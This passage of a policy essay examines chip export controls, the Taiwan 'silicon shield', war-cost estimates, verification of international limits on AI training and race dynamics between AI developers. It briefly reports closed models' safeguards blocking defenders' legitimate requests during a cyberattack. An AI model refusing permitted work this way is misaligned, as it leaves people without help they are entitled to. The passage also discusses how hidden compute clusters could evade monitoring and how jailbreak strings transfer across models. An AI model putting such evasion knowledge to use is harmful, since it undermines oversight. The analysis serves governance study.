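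Mulder accepts much of this for Germany, where he thinks war was probably inevitable at some point. He sees more choice in Italy's decision to fight alongside Germany, and more still in Japan's. Some Japanese leaders wanted good relations with Britain and the United States, and others would rather have fought the Soviet Union. The evidence fits a limited version of his claim, that fear of blockade influenced when these countries attacked and which territories they took first more than whether they were aggressive at all. Sanctions had a better record against weaker states. The League's threats restrained Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s, and neither had the means to seize the supplies it might lose.

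### How chips differ from oil

In the interview, Mulder compares the 1941 embargo with today's controls on chips. America, Britain and the Netherlands are taking part again, but Japan, the target in 1941, has joined them, and the target is now China. He does not claim that today's situation is as dangerous, and there are good reasons to think it is less so.

An invader could use a captured oilfield. Allied engineers wrecked the wells and refineries of the East Indies before they retreated, yet by 1943 Japan had restored output to about three-quarters of its 1940 level, although American submarines then sank many of the tankers. A captured chip factory would be harder to use. It would need spare parts and technicians from ASML, chemicals from Japan, engineers willing to work for the occupier, and new designs every year or two. Foreign suppliers would almost certainly cut it off. Taiwan is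 a special case because Beijing's claim to the island has nothing to do with chips.

A country that loses its chip supply is also under less time pressure than one that loses its oil, because a navy burns its oil while installed accelerators keep working for years. In 2026 China left about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong to protect its domestic chipmakers, which suggests that it does not fear running out soon.

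The sense of a closing window could still return if leaders come to believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain a lasting military advantage. Being behind would then matter more than having too few chips for daily needs. In the earlier example, a country without imports fell to 15% of its starting position relative to a rival within two years, although most of its chips still worked. The belief could be dangerous even if it were wrong, just as exaggerated accounts of the 1914–18 blockade influenced German planning 20 years later. A country that is falling behind might attack its rival's factories or data centres, since it could slow the rival down without capturing them.

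Minerals are closer to oil, because a mine can keep producing under a new owner, although rare-earth refineries are harder to replace. Japan again faces a partial embargo, this time on the heavy rare earths and yttrium it buys from China. It has responded by financing an Australian supplier, recycling and joining a Group of Seven plan to diversify. Japan is a very different country from the one that went to war in 1941, but it can also now buy from other sellers, which it could not do then. Here trade with third countries reduces the danger. It may make a war with China less damaging for Japan, as Martin and colleagues would predict, but it also removes the motive for seizing another country's mines.

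Richard Maass, who reviewed Copeland's book, points out that in most of its cases the great powers were competing to control a third region that both thought they needed, as Japan and Russia did in Manchuria, rather than fighting over trade with each other. The nearest equivalents in AI are places with minerals or cheap energy, such as the Gulf, where American and Chinese companies both want to build. A supplier that shuts its rival out of such a region gives the rival a reason to fear for its future supply, even if the two still trade heavily.

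## Would less reliance on Taiwan's factories make a war over Taiwan more likely?

It depends on which country reduces its reliance. If China made all its own chips, it would lose less in a war, which would probably raise the risk a little. American self-sufficiency could raise or lower the risk, and the years before the American factories are ready may be the most dangerous. But Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political and older than the chip industry, so the military balance and Taiwanese politics probably matter more than where companies make chips.

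### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from attack. Craig Addison popularised the term in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank. The argument has four premises:

1. China needs Taiwanese chips.
2. The United States needs them too, so it would probably defend the island.
3. A war would stop the factories.
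4. Leaders give this loss real weight when they decide whether to fight.

China needs Taiwan less than it did. China and Hong Kong bought an average of 57% of Taiwan's exports of chips and data-processing units from 2017 to 2022, but only 30.9% in 2025, according to the data site Voronoi. The American share rose from 4% to 29.7%.

The break is sharper in AI. American rules largely stop TSMC from making advanced accelerators for Chinese designers, and Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, which is the gap the November rule targets. Beijing may widen the break itself. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that it has asked companies whether it should bar TSMC and other foreign manufacturers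 from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

China still needs Taiwan's chips for ordinary electronics. Taiwan supplies about a third of China's semiconductors, according to Asia Times. Bloomberg Economics (2026) reports that TSMC makes most of the processors that Xiaomi, Vivo and Oppo buy for their phones.

American dependence on Taiwan has grown. U.S. imports of Taiwanese AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025, by Voronoi's count. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. But this dependence does not commit Washington to fight. During his 2024 campaign, Donald Trump suggested Taiwan should pay for its defence, and as president he has avoided explicitly promising to defend it.

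Few people dispute that a war would stop the factories. Many are near military targets, cyberattacks could cut their power, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. An occupier could not run them without foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that this network of suppliers is what deters China. They point out that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong reason to seize it.

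### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year.

| Change in GDP after one year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

In the war scenario, South Korea would lose 23% and the European Union 10.9%.

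In both scenarios the world loses Taiwan's chip factories, which have 62% of the capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31% of the capacity for simpler ones. The output of products that contain chips then falls in line with the chip supply, because a car can't be finished if it lacks even one chip. In a war, trade between the United States and China also stops, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and China withholds its own simpler chips. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern conflicts.

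The estimate could be too high, since Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last only a few months but counts a full year, and companies might have stocks of chips. It could also be too low, because it leaves out China's likely ban on mineral exports, may understate a crash in AI shares, and assumes that neither side uses nuclear weapons or strikes the other's homeland. If every industry that depends on chips had to stop, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

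The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about $1.6 trillion, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*. Bloomberg's blockade figure comes to nearly $6 trillion, but it also includes the effects on other industries, trade and financial markets. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, said in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

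China's economy would lose more than America's in either case, but America would lose more in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's 2026 output has about 20 times the computing power of China's, but nearly all of it depends on Taiwan.

China would still need years to catch up, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working. By CSET's figures, the United States controls five times as much compute as China. If the American total stopped growing and China's grew by a fraction g each year, China would draw level after

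t = ln 5 / ln(1 + g)

years. That is four years if China's compute grows by 50% a year and about six if it grows by 30%. A war would probably slow that growth. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, expects Washington to end chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling, and Huawei still uses foreign memory.

Rebuilding the lost capacity elsewhere could take about as long. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began production there in late 2024, with all its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) predicts that alternative sources of supply will take decades to develop, and adds that a company that switches to another chip must also change its software and repeat certification. Recovery would be much faster after a blockade that left the factories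 intact, though Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could still take months if the plants had stood idle.

### Three kinds of independence

A small model helps to keep the effects apart. Suppose that Beijing attacks only if

[d × q₁ + (1 − d) × q₀] × V > C

where V is the value it places on taking Taiwan, C is the cost of a war and d is the chance that the United States intervenes. China's chance of winning is q₁ if it does and q₀ if it does not. The numbers below are invented, with V = 100, q₁ = 0.4 and q₀ = 0.9.

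| | Chance of American intervention | Expected gain from attacking | Cost of war | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 60 | 65 | No |
| China makes its own chips | 60% | 60 | 58 | Yes |
| America makes its own and cares less about Taiwan | 40% | 70 | 65 | Yes |
| America makes its own and has less to lose by fighting | 80% | 50 | 65 | No |

A self-sufficient China would lose less from a war over Taiwan. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, most of China's 8.9% loss of GDP comes from missing chips, so domestic factories could remove much of it. They would not replace the trade with America and its allies that China would lose in a full war. By Pham and Scholten's reasoning, progress in chipmaking machines could matter more than progress in chips, since it might one day let China keep captured Taiwanese factories running. Under Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations,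 however, self-sufficiency could make war less likely, because China would have less reason to fear being cut off from foreign supplies.

Making more chips in the United States could weaken Washington's motive to defend Taiwan. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, proposed a firm commitment to Taiwan only until the United States no longer needed its chips, which he expected by 2028. The opposite argument is that dependence on Taiwan could discourage a president from intervening. Fighting would shut down the plants that American AI depends on, so a president might accept Chinese control of the island if the chips kept coming. With enough chipmaking capacity at home, a president would risk less by intervening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar case in September 2025, when he proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs.

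Relocation takes time, and an attack would set American AI back most while the move was still unfinished. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, expect no real American independence from Taiwan before 2030 and warn that Beijing might see a shrinking window of opportunity. The danger arises if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is about to gain a permanent lead in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that Chinese leaders believe this now. Catching up would also take so long that an attack would be a poor way to win the race, though it could still slow a rival down.

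President Trump expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by 2029. TSMC plans to put only about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. The risky period could therefore be long.

Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, as chip production grows in America and Europe. Germany would have less reason to care whether Taiwan's factories survived. It could also keep sanctions on China for longer, and would be under less pressure to urge Taipei to give in during a blockade. Germany's greater ability to withstand a conflict seems more important than its weaker interest in the factories, because Europe cannot deter China militarily but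 can threaten its trade.

### Do chips matter to Beijing?

Sceptics of the shield think these calculations leave out what Chinese leaders care about most. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed, and fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, when the company was still small. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and none of the law's conditions concerns the economy. In May 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between China and the United States and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

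The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large trade with Europe, which supports this view. The proposal to keep Chinese designers away from TSMC also makes little sense if Beijing hopes to capture the company's factories.

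Some Chinese commentators link control of Taiwan to its chip industry. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a state-backed think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, though Chen was not speaking for the government.

War games differ in how much chips matter. A 2023 CSIS study, which simulated an invasion 24 times, dealt with ships, missiles and troops, not factories. Compute mattered more in a game about how states might behave in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, and that it led the Chinese military to take over TSMC's plants. That share is probably too high for the real world, because a game about AI encourages its players to think about compute.

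The sceptics are probably right about why Beijing wants Taiwan, but their evidence is less useful for predicting when Beijing would act or whether it would choose an invasion or a blockade. The prospect of losing chip supplies could still affect those choices.

### What Taiwanese officials and analysts want

Taiwan's government accepts factories abroad but wants to keep most production at home. In October 2025 Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected Lutnick's proposal for an equal split. Taiwan agreed to the $250 billion investment deal in January 2026, but in February it called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible" (cited in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, 2026). The Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in Washington, but it thinks closer ties between the two countries' companies could strengthen the shield.

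Taiwan's government also avoids threatening to withhold chips. Digital Today's *Taiwan considers sweeping controls on AI chip exports to China* reports that Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung does not want to "weaponise" them. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that Taiwan presented itself at a trade show in September as a reliable democratic supplier and signalled that it would share the benefits with like-minded partners.

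Two 2026 essays from Ketagalan Media, an outlet that covers Taiwan, show how analysts differ. *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from what its companies can do rather than where they do it, and that plants in Arizona give Americans more reason to prevent a disruption. *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* is more cautious. It compares Taiwan with the Confederacy, which withheld cotton during the American Civil War to try to force Britain to help. Taiwan is not withholding anything, so its position is more resilient in the short term, but its government has less control over how quickly the advantage disappears.

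Some American commentators expect the same effect as the first essay but dislike it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment will give the United States an economic stake large enough to draw it into a war with a nuclear power. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former White House official, thinks Taiwan's place in AI is irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but worries about underinvestment in its defences.

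### What evidence could settle it?

The most systematic evidence for the shield comes from the research behind Pham and Scholten's *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). It examines international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by the cases that escalated. It finds that trade in complex supply chains generally favours peace, and that bringing production home can harm it. No past crisis involved anything quite like TSMC, so this is only indirect evidence about Taiwan.

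China's behaviour since 2022 fits more than one explanation. Its share of Taiwan's chip exports has fallen by nearly half, and its pressure on the island has risen since 2024, as the theory predicts. But political events could also explain the tension. Bloomberg's index of tension in the strait peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei, and rose again after President Lai Ching-te took office.

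If Beijing bars its companies from using TSMC, researchers could check whether military activity rises afterwards without a political trigger. They could also track whether support in Congress for arming Taiwan falls as Arizona's chip output grows. They could test for the same effect sooner with opinion surveys that tell some respondents, but not others, that the United States will soon make its own chips. Chinese chip purchases could also give warning of a blockade, because a government planning one while its companies still needed Taiwanese chips would probably want them to build up stocks first, as Huawei did before its supply from TSMC ended in 2020.

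## Does a world of national AI programmes make AI itself harder to keep safe?

Most national AI programmes probably do little harm to AI safety, because they run or adapt existing models on chips from a few known suppliers. A country that trains frontier models adds a competitor to the race, and one that makes its own chips weakens the most promising way to check compliance with limits on AI development. Concentration is also dangerous, because it lets one government decide who may use the best defensive tools. The evidence is thin on both sides, because no government has yet used control of chips to enforce a safety limit and only the United States and China have frontier developers.

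### Why chips are easier to track than models

Anyone who holds a model can copy it, but a large training run needs thousands of accelerators, and nearly all of them depend on TSMC, ASML and three memory makers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how governments could use this concentration to enforce an international limit on AI training. They divide the work into three tasks:

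1. Follow each new accelerator from the factory to a data centre that inspectors monitor.
2. Check that the monitored chips do only permitted work.
3. Find chips that their owners have not declared.

Concentrated chip production helps most with tracking new chips. A few factories can report everything they make, and governments can restrict sales to data centres that accept inspection. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors still had doubts, the operator could cut power to the whole site.

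Undeclared chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Analysts can usually recognise a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts by the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The last column below assumes that a hidden cluster would train models as efficiently as the one that produced South Korea's A.X K1.

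| Cluster size, in H100s | What might give it away | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant and about 100 megawatts of demand | 5 to 8 weeks |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | 12 to 18 months |
| 1,000 | Very little, since its chillers resemble a hospital's | 10 to 15 years |
| 100 | Nothing visible, since it fits in a 12-metre container | More than 100 years |

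Satellites could therefore find most clusters able to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within about a year. But the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the strictest limit, 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach it in five to eight weeks, and A.X K1, trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, would already have exceeded it. The same proposal would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, roughly the two-server fallback that an office of 10,000 people might keep. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit, and the search would become harder each time.

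The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also leave out the politics, including how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

### What a separate chip supply would change

A country that makes its own accelerators weakens every part of this scheme. Outsiders lose the sales records, so to work out how many chips Huawei makes they have to estimate factory output and guess how much memory smugglers supplied. They also lose the power to set conditions, because a rule like Washington's November rule on data centres with Chinese tenants could demand safety tests only from customers who need American chips. Some proposals would build controls into the chip, such as a licence that the authorities must renew before the chip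 will run, but a national designer could leave these out.

The search for hidden chips would be affected most. If all new chips go straight to monitored sites, inspectors have to search for existing undeclared chips only once, when the agreement begins. A factory outside the system would keep producing more undeclared chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's 2026 output would fill about eleven clusters of the largest size in the table.

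Several methods would still work. Satellites can be used without anyone's permission, and inspectors, cameras and power meters work whoever made the chips, provided the host government lets them in. Chip factories are harder to hide than data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could now secretly build one for frontier accelerators. Sales of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory would also give clues to China's chip output while its chipmakers need foreign supplies, although smuggled memory has already gone unrecorded.

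For tracking chips, a factory's location matters less than whether the host government cooperates. Japan's Rapidus will make chips outside Taiwan, but it uses ASML's machines, and Japan could share records with inspectors as easily as Taiwan could. China is the difficult case because the United States has so far used its power over chips to hold the country back, and a Chinese official could reasonably see a tracking system as another way to enforce export controls. That suspicion would remain even if the controls had little to do with China's decision to make its own chips.

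### Would more developers cut more corners?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out the argument that racing makes AI less safe. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and the still stronger systems that might follow. A developer can build AGI faster by ignoring safety. One that fears losing the race has reason to spend less on safety research and to keep its work secret from outsiders who might notice a problem. State backing adds to the pressure if the government treats second place as a threat to the nation.

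Even careful developers disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Suppose that each of n developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and that they judge independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 19% for two developers, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Developers that share methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

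Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, reached a similar result with a model in which teams choose how much care to take. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the model, teams also take greater risks when they know more about each other. Verification could therefore intensify the race it is meant to control if it reveals how far each side has got.

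But countries differ in how much they gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and finds that a race tends to be the only stable outcome when they are nearly level. A simpler calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose that a rival is already racing. A country that joins in raises the chance of a catastrophe from p to p′, and has a chance w of winning if no catastrophe happens. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C, joining pays only if

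(1 − p′)w > (p′ − p)C

If p is 10%, p′ is 15% and C is 5, a country with an even chance of winning should race, because 0.425 is more than 0.25. A country with a 5% chance should not, because 0.04 is less than 0.25. These numbers are invented, but a middle power years behind has little to gain by racing unless its government overrates its chances or wants the prestige.

Some people think racing can make AI safer. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to work on safety. On this view, extra competitors are dangerous because they shrink the lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether AI systems would pursue the goals people intend, and that China might go to war before it accepted American dominance. Rendall's two colleagues,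 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

The limited evidence comes mostly from public statements. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, warn of losing ground to competitors, which suggests that rivalry weakens support for rules. However, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, since its public statements and behaviour don't clearly point that way. This evidence concerns the two leaders, the United States and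 China, and does not show that a Korean or Indian programme has led an American laboratory to cut its safety work.

### Which national programmes matter?

| Type of programme | Example | Added pressure to race | Effect on tracking chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs existing models on local machines | Translation in the Swiss canton of Ticino | Almost none | None, since the chips come from known sellers |
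| Trains models below the frontier | South Korea's A.X K1 | Little | None |
| Trains frontier models | No middle power yet | Potentially large, if it gets close to the leaders | Small, since suppliers can still count the chips |
| Makes accelerators outside the shared supply chain | Huawei and SMIC in China | Potentially large | Severe |

The European Union's planned gigafactories come closest to moving a middle power into the third row. A site with 25,000 processors as fast as the H100 would take five to seven months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and two to three years to match the training of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Newer chips would shorten those times, but the leaders will have newer chips too. Leicht reports in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that many AI safety advocates have hesitated to support European data centres because they might add another competitor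 to the race. That worry looks premature at this scale. But building a smaller national model trains engineers who could later work on a larger one, so a government's plans matter as well as its present hardware.

Running open-weight models locally creates a different safety problem, because nobody outside can correct a ministry's copy. Anthropic could put a new filter on Fable 5 for all its users in July because it controlled access to the model. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3, Moonshot AI could only ask people to stop using the copies they had saved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that the spread of powerful models lets more groups do frontier research, which makes a coordinated pause harder. A ministry that downloads a public model adds almost nothing to that spread, because the developer has already released it to everyone.

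### The dangers of concentration

Stopping every middle-power programme would not affect the main race, between the United States and China. Together they hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, and their best models are close. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* collects 2026 estimates that put Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind. If near-equals have the strongest reason to race, these two countries are already the most dangerous pair. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

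Concentration also lets a few companies or one government withhold the tools that others need for defence. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The June order then took Mythos 5 away from foreign defenders. Safeguards can also block defenders without an order. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the defenders turned to an open Chinese model because the safeguards of closed American ones had blocked their requests, Roytburg reports. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. His business depends on open models, but the blocked requests are an example of the problem he described.

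Countries that rely on the same one or two models share those models' flaws. A single jailbreak or hidden fault could affect hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries on the same day. National models reduce this risk only if they fail in different ways, and many probably don't, because they are adapted from the same few foreign models and can keep the original weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat open models' safeguards often worked on closed models too. A model trained from scratch, such as Switzerland's Apertus, should add more variety than another version of Llama, though it may be easier to trick if its developers have less money for safety work.

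### Can middle powers test models and demand safeguards?

A country can test frontier models without building one. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which had access to Mythos, published an evaluation of how the model performed in simulated cyberattacks. The testing hardware is fairly cheap, since a country can usually test a closed model on its developer's servers and a large open one on a few dozen accelerators. Evaluators need skilled staff more than a national supercomputer. They also need the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release, and an American order like the one in June could override that consent.

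Turning test results into better safeguards is harder. Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that they should focus on defences against criminals and terrorists who use it. The main attempt to steer those companies is the European Union's AI Act. The Union has repeatedly delayed its enforcement, and Leicht expects any company that finds the Act burdensome to ask Washington for help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* also argues that middle powers do not control whether or how frontier AI gets built. A single middle power probably cannot force a frontier developer to change course, but independent tests are still useful because a government has to know what attackers can do before it can choose its defences.

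Few governments currently connect sovereignty with safety. Stanford FSI found that debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence and market power and seldom address large cross-border dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. After the June order, officials abroad worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the hacking ability that had alarmed Washington. The memo suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country with its own AI to fall back on could more easily refuse.

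### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the American side raised the misuse of AI, while the Chinese side mostly criticised American restrictions on its industry. Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no second round of AI talks under Biden.

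Talks resumed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of wider trade consultations. At their Washington summit days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these notifications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)) but signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

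According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These agreements are modest. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, even though direct lines existed. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the alert system would do little to reduce competition and leaves out the companies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, because the two governments can share warnings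 without first trusting each other.

Chip controls keep coming up around the talks, but none of the commitments covers chips or limits on training. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. In November the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions three days before the leaders met, but the leaders still reached the military understanding. This suggests that controls need not block small agreements, though they could well block larger ones. Geopolitechs describes Chinese analysts who find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington tightens its chip rules, and who suspect that joint tests would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Beijing will treat stricter controls as a breach of the two leaders' October 2025 truce. It suggests that Washington could offer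 important Chinese firms closely supervised use of Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software, in exchange for restraint.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes oversight that would not depend on tracking chips. Independent auditors would test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that people could lose control of it. Companies that host open-weight models would refuse any that lacked a certificate. This would cover released models whether they were trained on Huawei's or Nvidia's chips. It would miss a model that a government trained in secret and kept for itself, and inspectors would still need to know where the chips are to find it.
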